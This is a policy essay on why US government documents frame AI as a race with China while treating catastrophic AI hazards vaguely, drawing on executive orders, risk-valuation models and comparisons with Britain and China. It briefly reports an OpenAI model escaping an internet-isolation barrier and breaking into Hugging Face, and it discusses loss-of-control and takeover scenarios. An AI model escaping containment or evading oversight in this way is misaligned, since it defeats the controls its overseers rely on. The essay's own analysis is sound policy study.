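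The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026).

Accounts of who persuaded him differ. The best supported claim is that Sacks, by then out of government, called him. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) cites reports that Sacks telephoned Trump that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in the race. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Zuckerberg also called. Musk denied this and said he had spoken to Trump only after the decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Semafor also named all three men, citing people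 familiar with the matter, and reported that the push worked because it reached sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

The industry was split again. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system. Both were already sharing models with the government, so the order would have meant fewer changes for them than for companies that were not. Musk and Zuckerberg were developing rival models. Sacks also had a concern unrelated to China. He feared that a later administration could make the voluntary tests compulsory.

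*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the draft about as mild as a serious response could be, though Frazier was not a neutral judge because he had earlier proposed a similar review period. The paper also quotes an unnamed source with a blunter explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". If that is right, Trump would have made the same decision anyway, and the race was a respectable reason to give for it.

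Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, twelve days later. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found that the main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Companies had reportedly asked for 14. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), kept the draft's ban on mandatory licensing and its opening passage, which credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The officials who wanted the testing had already written the competition framing into their own order, so the callers did not have to introduce it.

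### One slogan, opposite demands

The companies disagree about what the government should do, which suggests that the government's view of China did not simply come from industry. The demands below come mostly from Transformer's account.

| Company | What it wanted in order to beat China | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips to China | Chinese customers |
| Anthropic | Tighter export controls on chips | Weaker Chinese rivals |
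| OpenAI | More data centres, government customers and training data | Computing power, sales and cheaper data |
| Scale AI | A larger Pentagon AI budget | Defence contracts |
| Meta, through the American Edge Project | No "patchwork" of state AI laws | Fewer rules to follow |

Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so controls cost it little, though this does not make its argument insincere. Biden's policy was closer to Anthropic's view and Trump's later policy was closer to Nvidia's.

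The pattern suggests that companies disagree more about what the AI race requires than about whether it exists. A company that denied the race would have trouble getting policymakers to listen, so even companies with opposite aims describe AI as a race.

### Funders who feared catastrophe

Some of the money behind American policy on China came from people who worried mainly that AI was dangerous. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs, works partly to prevent global catastrophes. It funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer traces important work on Biden's chip controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on Schmidt's commission.

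The foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. These ties to AI companies create a possible conflict of interest, but people could support the policy without one. Those who expect AGI soon, and expect whoever gets it first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, have reason to fear both an accident and a Chinese victory. Advanced chips are scarce and easier to control than ideas, so restricting them seems to reduce both risks.

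The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise links the October 2022 controls to advocates of governing AI through computing power. It credits Sullivan with supplying the national security argument those advocates needed.

The chip controls fit poorly with the industry explanation of the framing, because they cost Nvidia sales and some of the people who promoted them wanted to slow dangerous AI. The controls still strengthened the competition framing, since a policy aimed only at China is easiest to defend as a way of beating China. As a result, people who fear catastrophe can help produce documents that hardly mention it.

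### Who held the view first

The Pentagon was planning around military AI before most of this lobbying began, and officials sometimes pressed a reluctant industry to join the race. Under its "Third Offset" strategy of 2014, which Work led, the Pentagon planned to use autonomous systems and other new technology to preserve an American advantage over China and Russia. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage after its employees protested. The following year Defence Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

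WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes a similar, later consensus. Officials agreed that China should be constrained but disagreed about whether to restrict it broadly or use narrower measures that left industry more room.

A few companies did try to plant specific beliefs. According to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. This was an attempt to create the strongest version of the framing, a race to AGI, but one official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The congressional China commission still called for an American Manhattan Project seven years later, though nothing ties its recommendation to that meeting. There is also no public evidence that companies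 influenced the Annual Threat Assessments, which give the same date for China's ambition as China's own plan.

Government may also favour companies without being persuaded to. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on a theory in political economy that states often have reasons to rely on powerful corporations instead of constraining them. If officials think American power depends on a few AI companies, they will treat those companies' setbacks as national ones, and little of this would appear in lobbying records.

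Trump's belief in an AI race did not depend on the companies that build the most capable models. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk, who head leading AI companies, asked the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump refused, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He and his allies dismissed the executives' worries as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The administration had also considered banning Chinese open models despite protests from Nvidia and other companies (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). Trump could still count on support from other parts of the industry.

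Companies seem to have more control over how binding the rules are. A few weeks after the request for a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord, which asks AI companies for four layers of safety controls. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg had the idea at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and circulated a draft, which Huang and administration officials helped shape. The accord is a hazard document by the usual test, since its safeguards apply to American companies, but it had no penalties or deadlines when Trump signed it.

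## Why unprecedented risks are hard to price

Officials can more easily justify penalties and deadlines for a danger they can measure. Nobody can measure the danger of an AI catastrophe well, because there has never been one. Officials may have an innocent reason for writing so little about it, since their usual methods of comparing risks need numbers and experts do not agree on any for this risk.

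### How governments rank risks

Governments often rank risks by likelihood and harm, as safety engineers do. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a grid on which officials place 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, scoring each for likelihood and harm.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
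| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

Officials estimate likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two years for attacks, because hostile plans change faster. For each risk, they describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Departments score the risks they own, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, so an agency's mission matters here too.

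The grid suits floods and power cuts, but it is crude for very severe or very unlikely risks. The loss of drinking water gets the top impact score, so human extinction could not score higher. The lowest likelihood score covers both a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-billion chance. A 0.1% chance of losing all of Britain's roughly 69 million people amounts to 69,000 expected deaths, but it would get the same scores as a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills several thousand.

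The British government does not place AI on this grid. It classes AI as a "chronic" risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses such risks by a separate method. It defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life, which does not describe a sudden loss of control. However, the science department's own AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, as a minister confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026).

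### Missing precedents and short horizons

Geologists can use past events to estimate how often the largest volcanic eruptions occur, at about one every 15,000 years, and how often asteroids three kilometres wide strike, at about one every 10 million years. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) cites both figures but reports little evidence of any kind for judging the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. It would also be hard to write a worst-case scenario for such a catastrophe under British government guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), which requires officials to base these scenarios on background information such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent.

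Without a base rate, officials have to ask experts. In surveys of machine learning researchers in 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. In a similar survey in 2019, the median was 2%. In a later survey of more than 2,500 researchers, it was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Because the wording could double the answer, many respondents probably had no firm number in mind.

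Medians also don't show how far individuals disagree. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 22 forecasters and specialists chosen because they disagreed. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

A short time horizon also makes long-term risks look small. Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, another written answer, explained that the British register covers emergencies likely over the next two to five years. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% over five years. But AI risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, and the short horizon is a weaker reason to discount it if dangerous systems may arrive soon. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, warn that AI could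 force decisions on American leaders "this decade, if not during this presidential term".

### What a small cut in the risk is worth

Economists can put a value on reducing a risk even when they are unsure how large it is. American agencies do this with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies estimate such figures from surveys and from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

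Suppose a policy cut the chance that everyone in the United States dies by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. With about 340 million Americans, the benefit would be:

340 million × $13 million × 0.001 = $4.42 trillion

The answer changes in proportion to the probability.

| Cut in the chance that everyone dies | Value per person | Value for the country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $130,000 | $44.2 trillion |
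| 1 in 1,000 | $13,000 | $4.42 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,300 | $442 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $130 | $44.2 billion |

The amount in the bottom row would fund a large research programme. The amount in the top row is about one and a half times the annual GDP of the United States. How much to spend therefore depends on which row applies, and experts cannot say which one does.

The method is also least reliable where the sums are largest. Workers and car buyers make choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000. But at $13 million per life, cutting the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $130,000 per person, while annual output per person is about $85,000. People who had already given up that much would value their remaining money more and pay less for further safety, so multiplying by $13 million probably overstates what they would pay. On the other hand, the calculation treats extinction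 as 340 million separate deaths, which leaves out foreigners, future generations and the loss of everything people have built.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has shown that the level of AI risk worth accepting depends heavily on how people value extra wealth. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) asked what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for AI that greatly sped up economic growth. The answer was 33% under one standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and 2% or less if it loses its appeal faster. If AI also halved death rates from disease, a risk of about 25% became acceptable even under the second assumption. Economists use all these assumptions in ordinary work, where the choice between them matters much less.

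### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending

Some writers argue for preventing catastrophes by pointing to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot use that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

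Here, a global catastrophe means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risks over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these risks come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

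Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value the benefit in three steps:

1. The catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the measures save about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
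3. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the sum falls to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

With what they consider more realistic assumptions, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit the available evidence, and find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. No data could confirm this judgement. On their cautious assumptions, the programme costs more than it is worth if the true cut is below about 0.06 percentage points.

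The case is also mainly about pandemics. The itemised costs total about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk. Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic measures without estimating extinction risk, because the world has had about one pandemic as bad as Covid-19 in a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to justify spending on AI safety. Even so, $1 billion a year would be a large increase, since they estimate that total spending on preventing an AI catastrophe is under $100 million a year.

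### Jones's estimate for AI alone

A model devoted to AI gives much larger figures. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people at risk. In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best division satisfies

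s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk, and the responsiveness η is the percentage fall in the risk when safety spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, which is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million. With a responsiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

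The full model lets both the risk and its responsiveness to spending change as spending rises. In the baseline, the chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything, and the danger lasts ten years. Spending can remove at most half the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
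|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

Those proportions depend on Jones's inputs. The simulations drew the initial risk evenly from between 0 and 2%, so only one run in twenty started below 0.1%, where many sceptics would start. However, doubt about the risk does not by itself justify spending nothing. A planner might be 90% sure that the risk is 0.001% but think there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is about 0.5%, for which the model's recommended spending is 8.3% of GDP. Sceptics distrust such calculations because the high estimate accounts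 for nearly all of the average, even if it has the least evidence behind it.

Shulman and Thornley would spend about $1 billion a year on AI safety. Jones finds that spending one per cent of American GDP, or nearly $300 billion a year, is justified in most cases. The gap arises largely because Shulman and Thornley priced specific activities, while Jones assumed that more money would keep buying more safety. Nobody has a list of AI safety projects that would cost $300 billion a year, so even an official who accepted Jones's model would not know what to put in the budget.

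### What Congress asked for in 2022

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence law to get the government to assess such risks. As Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks*, the Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. An earlier Senate bill would have required the President to set up a committee of agencies and send Congress experts' estimates. The law instead required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment covering the next 30 years.

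The department commissioned the work from a research centre that RAND runs for it. The assessment by Willis and colleagues covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They did not make probabilities their main product because, they explain, evidence for several of the risks is sparse and asking experts for numbers would not fix that. They also thought that ranking such different dangers on one scale would hide more than it revealed. For each risk, they described how it might unfold, what harm it could do and what could reduce it.

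They treat AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, "like pouring gas on a fire". For example, it could help someone design a pathogen or give a commander a false warning of incoming nuclear missiles. They are more dismissive of the risk that AI will take power from humans, and find "no compelling evidence" that this will happen within 30 years. The footnote to that claim cites an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models acquire abilities suddenly, but neither topic settles whether people will keep control of AI until 2054.

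The dismissal is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the assessment, where Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence is not the same as low probability and call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. If so, the lack of evidence for a takeover within 30 years should offer little reassurance.

Their recommendations show how uncertainty can delay action. They advise governments to develop plans when assessments are based on "adequate evidence", and to do more research in the meantime. The evidence on AI is some of the weakest of the six, so governments following this advice would wait longest to plan for it. In the table of possible measures, the entry for responding to and recovering from an AI catastrophe is "not applicable", because the ways it might happen are too uncertain. They do list measures to prevent one, including a pause in AI development until safety protocols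 exist.

### A rival's victory has no price either

The difficulty of estimating unprecedented risks cannot explain the imbalance by itself, because the danger the documents emphasize most, that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, is just as hard to estimate. No country has ever gained such an advantage through AI. The closest precedent may be 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. It is also disputed whether AI could give anyone such a lead.

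Officials have written about the danger of falling behind China in AI without estimating it. When the congressional China commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, it gave no probability that China would otherwise build AGI first and no figure for the resulting loss. In 2025 the intelligence agencies used "almost certainly" about China's strategy, not its chance of success. In January 2026 Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment, without estimating either risk.

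Domination by a rival and catastrophe from an AI failure both have smaller precedents. Defenders of the competition framing can cite the industries and wars that countries have lost to rivals with better technology, and CAISI can measure the American lead in months. For AI failures, one precedent is the faulty trading software that cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day in 2012. Officials readily extrapolate from ordinary rivalry to possible domination, but they seldom apply the same reasoning to ordinary malfunctions and possible catastrophe.

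### What gets a danger into a plan

The other risks in RAND's assessment provide a rough test of what attracts official attention.

| Danger | Can anyone estimate the odds? | Is there an adversary? | Is there a remedy? | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No; estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Yes | Deterrence, defences, arms control | Plan for it constantly |
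| Large asteroid | Yes | No | Detection and experimental deflection | NASA has a planetary defence office |
| Supervolcano | Yes | No | None that is credible | No organised international monitoring |
| Rival's decisive lead in AI | No | Yes | Chip controls, data centres, military purchases | Put it at the centre of American AI plans |
| Loss of control over AI | No | No | Research and testing, with no recovery plan | Mention it briefly |

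Nuclear war gets a great deal of attention and supervolcanoes get little, even though there are reasonable estimates of the odds of a supereruption and no agreed estimate for nuclear war. Attention seems to depend more on whether a risk involves an adversary or has a usable remedy than on how well its odds are known. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these two factors, and attention can also produce remedies. For example, governments can track and perhaps deflect asteroids partly because they decided to pay for the research.

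The race with China is probably also easier to argue for because it fits a familiar story. Willis and colleagues note that people respond to risks as events more than as probabilities, and the race has a rival, a date and a well-known precedent in Sputnik. The best-known stories about losing control of machines are films such as *The Terminator*, which officials might hesitate to cite when discussing budgets.

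Remedies for falling behind in AI fit existing budgets. The Pentagon already buys software and the Commerce Department already restricts chip exports, so officials can ask for more of the same. Remedies for losing control of AI are less settled. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* because it was still uncertain which laws and policies would work.

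American administrative rules widen the difference. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down some regulations because agencies ignored the results. The requirement does not apply to money that Congress appropriates, so a Manhattan Project for AGI would need only the votes to fund it. Congress could also avoid the requirement by writing safety rules into a statute, but it has mostly left AI companies to voluntary commitments. An agency that wanted to require American laboratories to contain their models would therefore have to defend a benefit that depends on a disputed probability.

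## Testing the explanations against one another

Officials might write vaguely about AI catastrophe because people disagree about the odds, because their office has a narrow mission, because they are trained to look for enemies, or because their president dislikes regulation. All four explanations fit the imbalance in American documents, since people proposed them to account for it, but they make different predictions about other years, countries and technologies.

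| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency missions | Hazards get detailed treatment where an office is responsible for them | An office with an unchanged mission writes very different texts |
| Habits of threat assessment | Dangers without an enemy get little space in intelligence assessments, whatever the technology | Intelligence agencies discuss AI accidents readily |
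| Hawkishness on China | Hazard language shrinks as hostility to China grows | Hazard language is strongest when hostility is highest |
| Industry influence | Documents follow what the leading companies want | The government refuses them, or they ask for hazard language |
| Risks that are hard to price | Officials are vague about any danger without precedent, and more specific after incidents | Officials set precise rules for something that has never happened |
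| The president's own view | Language changes soon after a decision at the top | Presidents who disagree produce similar texts |
| The competition is real | Competition language follows the rival's progress, and hazard language follows the hazard | Either changes while the facts stay the same |

The simplest explanation is that the documents describe a competition because there is one. China wants to lead in AI, and its best models are only months behind the leading ones. But the rivalry doesn't explain why the documents contain so little about hazards, unless those hazards are also small or distant.

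The 2026 threat assessment offers some support for that addition. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence limits the assessment to serious threats "primarily during the next year", and few people expected an AI catastrophe by March 2027. But the agencies look well beyond a year when they discuss rivals' plans. They project that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from over 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they give China's AI target for 2030.

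### From Bletchley to the repeal

On 17 October 2023 the Biden administration tightened its controls on selling AI chips to China. Thirteen days later Biden signed an order on AI safety. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) begins with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and lists harms such as fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security. The only competition mentioned in that opening list is between companies, and the concern is that irresponsible use of AI might stifle it.

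Two days later, Britain opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

This sequence is a problem for the theory that hawkishness toward China reduces attention to AI's hazards. Public hostility to China was higher in 2023 than in any of the next three years, yet that autumn the US government used some of its strongest language about those hazards. Biden's officials evidently saw no contradiction between restricting chip exports to China and signing a safety declaration with it two weeks later.

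The industry explanation also needs adjusting, because in May 2023 the large AI companies were promoting the hazard framing, whatever their motives. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that month comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. Critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that small rivals could not afford.

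The retreat began on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so the DeepSeek shock cannot have caused the repeal, which Republicans had promised in their platform the previous July. They complained that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and the passage did not mention China.

The topics Trump's officials chose to cut also suggest a partisan motive. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told the government's standards institute to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks, but kept the evaluation of cyber and biological dangers. In February 2025, at the second summit after Bletchley, Vice President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

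The president's own view explains this episode best. Agency missions changed afterwards, when appointees rewrote them. The difficulty of estimating the risk explains little, because the odds were as disputed in 2023 as in 2025. Industry influence is harder to rule out. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in the same month the platform came out, partly because of Biden's treatment of technology start-ups, so the party may have adopted its donors' view or attracted donors who already agreed with it.

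### The return of hazards in 2026

The president's view doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because hazard language began to return in the spring of 2026 and Trump's term runs until 2029. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces his June order on testing to Anthropic's April announcement that its Mythos model posed a serious cyber danger.

In June the White House still used the language of victory. Its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". But the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that some tasks in Trump's order were similar to those in the order he had revoked. It also saw a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protection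 from cyberattacks. It mentions that the administration had required Anthropic, an American company, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which was a stronger measure than anything in the order.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. It can usefully be compared with Biden's 2024 memorandum because both are the same kind of document and concern many of the same agencies. Biden named both leadership and "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" of AI in his title (White House, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In the fact sheet for Trump's memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House boasts of the "premier AI-enabled fighting force". Yet Trump also required the AI that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and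 controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials under both presidents wanted AI they could control, as one would expect of agencies that have to use it. Biden had gone further by seeking tests of the AI that companies released to the public.

### Why Trump backed the accord

By September the evidence of danger went beyond tests. OpenAI had disclosed in August that one of its models got past a barrier meant to isolate it from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 13 September Trump still played down the need for checks, saying that he feared losing the American edge over China and that winning would itself help to address the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Twelve days later, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that he wanted to leave AI "exactly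 where it is".

On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes its four parts:

1. Companies should track their models' abilities in areas such as biology, check their alignment and block them from launching cyberattacks.
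2. A dedicated internal team should manage these controls.
3. An outside auditor should verify that the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee the team and see that the company fixes any problems.

These measures address hazards that exist whoever leads the race. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the dates the administration announced for them on 3 December. The companies have until 31 December to form their teams, hire auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold their first board reviews by the same date. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

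Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. That is probably right, but it does not explain the timing of Trump's change of course, since many of the failures were public while he was still dismissing the problem. He may also have needed wording he could accept. Under the draft that Zuckerberg reportedly supplied, companies would supervise themselves, and several of its practices were already standard at the leading laboratories. Trump could then praise "tremendous self-policing" without promising a regulator.

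Elections may also have mattered, since the midterms were five weeks away and AI was unpopular. But the administration set the deadlines a month after its party had lost, which suggests the accord was more than a campaign gesture.

The episode also weakens the claim that officials respond only to the state of the race. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open models, which were Chinese, had closed part of the gap in hacking ability since 2025. If a closer race left less room for safety, the White House should have asked for less of it. Defenders of the claim can reply that the hazards had also grown and officials were responding to both. This is plausible for 2026 but does not explain the retreat of 2025, when models were also becoming more capable.

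Incidents therefore seem to have put the hazard on the agenda, while companies and the president's dislike of regulation kept the response mild. Garekar had judged in mid-September that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. Trump's preference does not fully explain the use of voluntary promises, because Biden obtained similar ones from seven AI companies in July 2023, including a promise of testing by outsiders. Congress had given neither president a law that required such testing.

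Hawkish language persisted throughout and coexisted with hazard measures, as it had in 2023. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety as he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The accord also set up a test of the mission explanation. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the task force on AI (Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Clayton's office also produces the Annual Threat Assessment. If missions determine what agencies write, the 2027 edition should say much more about AI accidents. If it again has only two vague sentences on them, older habits of threat assessment will look more important.

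### Britain

British officials work from much the same evidence as American ones. The two countries share intelligence unusually closely, their analysts have similar training, and neither has a better estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. But Britain's AISI studies loss of control and has a far larger budget than its American counterpart.

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also raised the subject in his annual public speech in October 2025. He discussed autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", though he added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". The danger he described had no foreign enemy behind it and no precedent. The habits of threat assessment and the difficulty of estimating such a risk therefore do not always prevent intelligence chiefs from talking about loss of control. But this was one speech,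 not a formal assessment, and MI5's domestic mission may have made the subject easier to raise.

The mission explanation fits the two testing institutes less well. They began with similar missions and diverged mostly because their governments treated them differently.

Britain differs from the United States in other ways that might explain the contrast. It has no realistic prospect of leading the world in AI by itself, and even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is American-owned. A government with little chance of winning has less reason to describe AI as a race, but it can compete for something else. Rishi Sunak, who called the Bletchley summit as prime minister, wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

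British policy has also moved towards Washington's. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, the same week Britain renamed its institute. The comparison shows that a close American ally can take rivals seriously and still fund detailed work on accidents, but it cannot show whether Britain would do so if it were ahead.

### China

China avoids that problem because it does want to lead. Its 2017 plan set a target of world leadership and called for safe and controllable AI. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold others back. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in AI and for systems to monitor its risks and respond to emergencies.

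Chinese leaders are on the other side of the same rivalry, and they discuss both competition and hazards in the same texts. This counts against any theory in which competition leaves no room for hazards. It supports the mission explanation, because different offices tend to write the texts on competition and the texts on hazards. Economic and science planners set goals for industry and adoption, while experts working under the internet regulator drafted the safety framework that covers loss of control. The regulator also has political reasons to want controllable AI.

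The country that is behind also has little to lose by talking about safety. If the leader slows down, the follower catches up, and developing countries may prefer a power that talks about sharing benefits. American officials can accuse Chinese officials of insincerity, just as Chinese officials accuse them. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) found that each country saw the other as the problem.

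The comparison is also incomplete, because China publishes no equivalent of the Annual Threat Assessment and its military and intelligence agencies may describe AI quite differently in secret. It would be fairer to compare China's public texts with American civilian ones, which also contain more hazard language than the intelligence reports do.

### Biotechnology and nuclear weapons

The most useful comparison is within the 2026 threat assessment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence begins the chapter on weapons of mass destruction with governments' fears of one another and the competition between them, then describes Chinese, Russian and North Korean programmes at length. It also writes that new biotechnology could produce new biological threats or raise the chance of "biological safety events resulting in the unintentional release of pathogens". The chapter contains nothing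 else about laboratory accidents, and the office gives no country, likelihood or past case for them.

The agencies treat loss of control over AI in almost exactly the same way. But laboratory accidents have killed people, and the agencies have investigated whether one caused the Covid-19 pandemic, so a lack of precedent cannot explain their silence here. There is also no obvious biotechnology lobby that wants them to talk about a race. On nuclear weapons, they discuss the danger of war between India and Pakistan, but the chapter does not mention accidental detonations or false alarms. This comparison considerably strengthens the explanation that the agencies habitually look for an adversary, and the related explanation about their missions.

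Dangers that don't come from an adversary also disappeared from the document together. Unlike the editions under Biden, the 2026 edition has no section on disease or climate change, and it mentions extreme weather as a cause of migration. The disappearance of AI hazards was part of a wider change in what the agencies' leaders wanted, so no explanation specific to AI can fully account for it.

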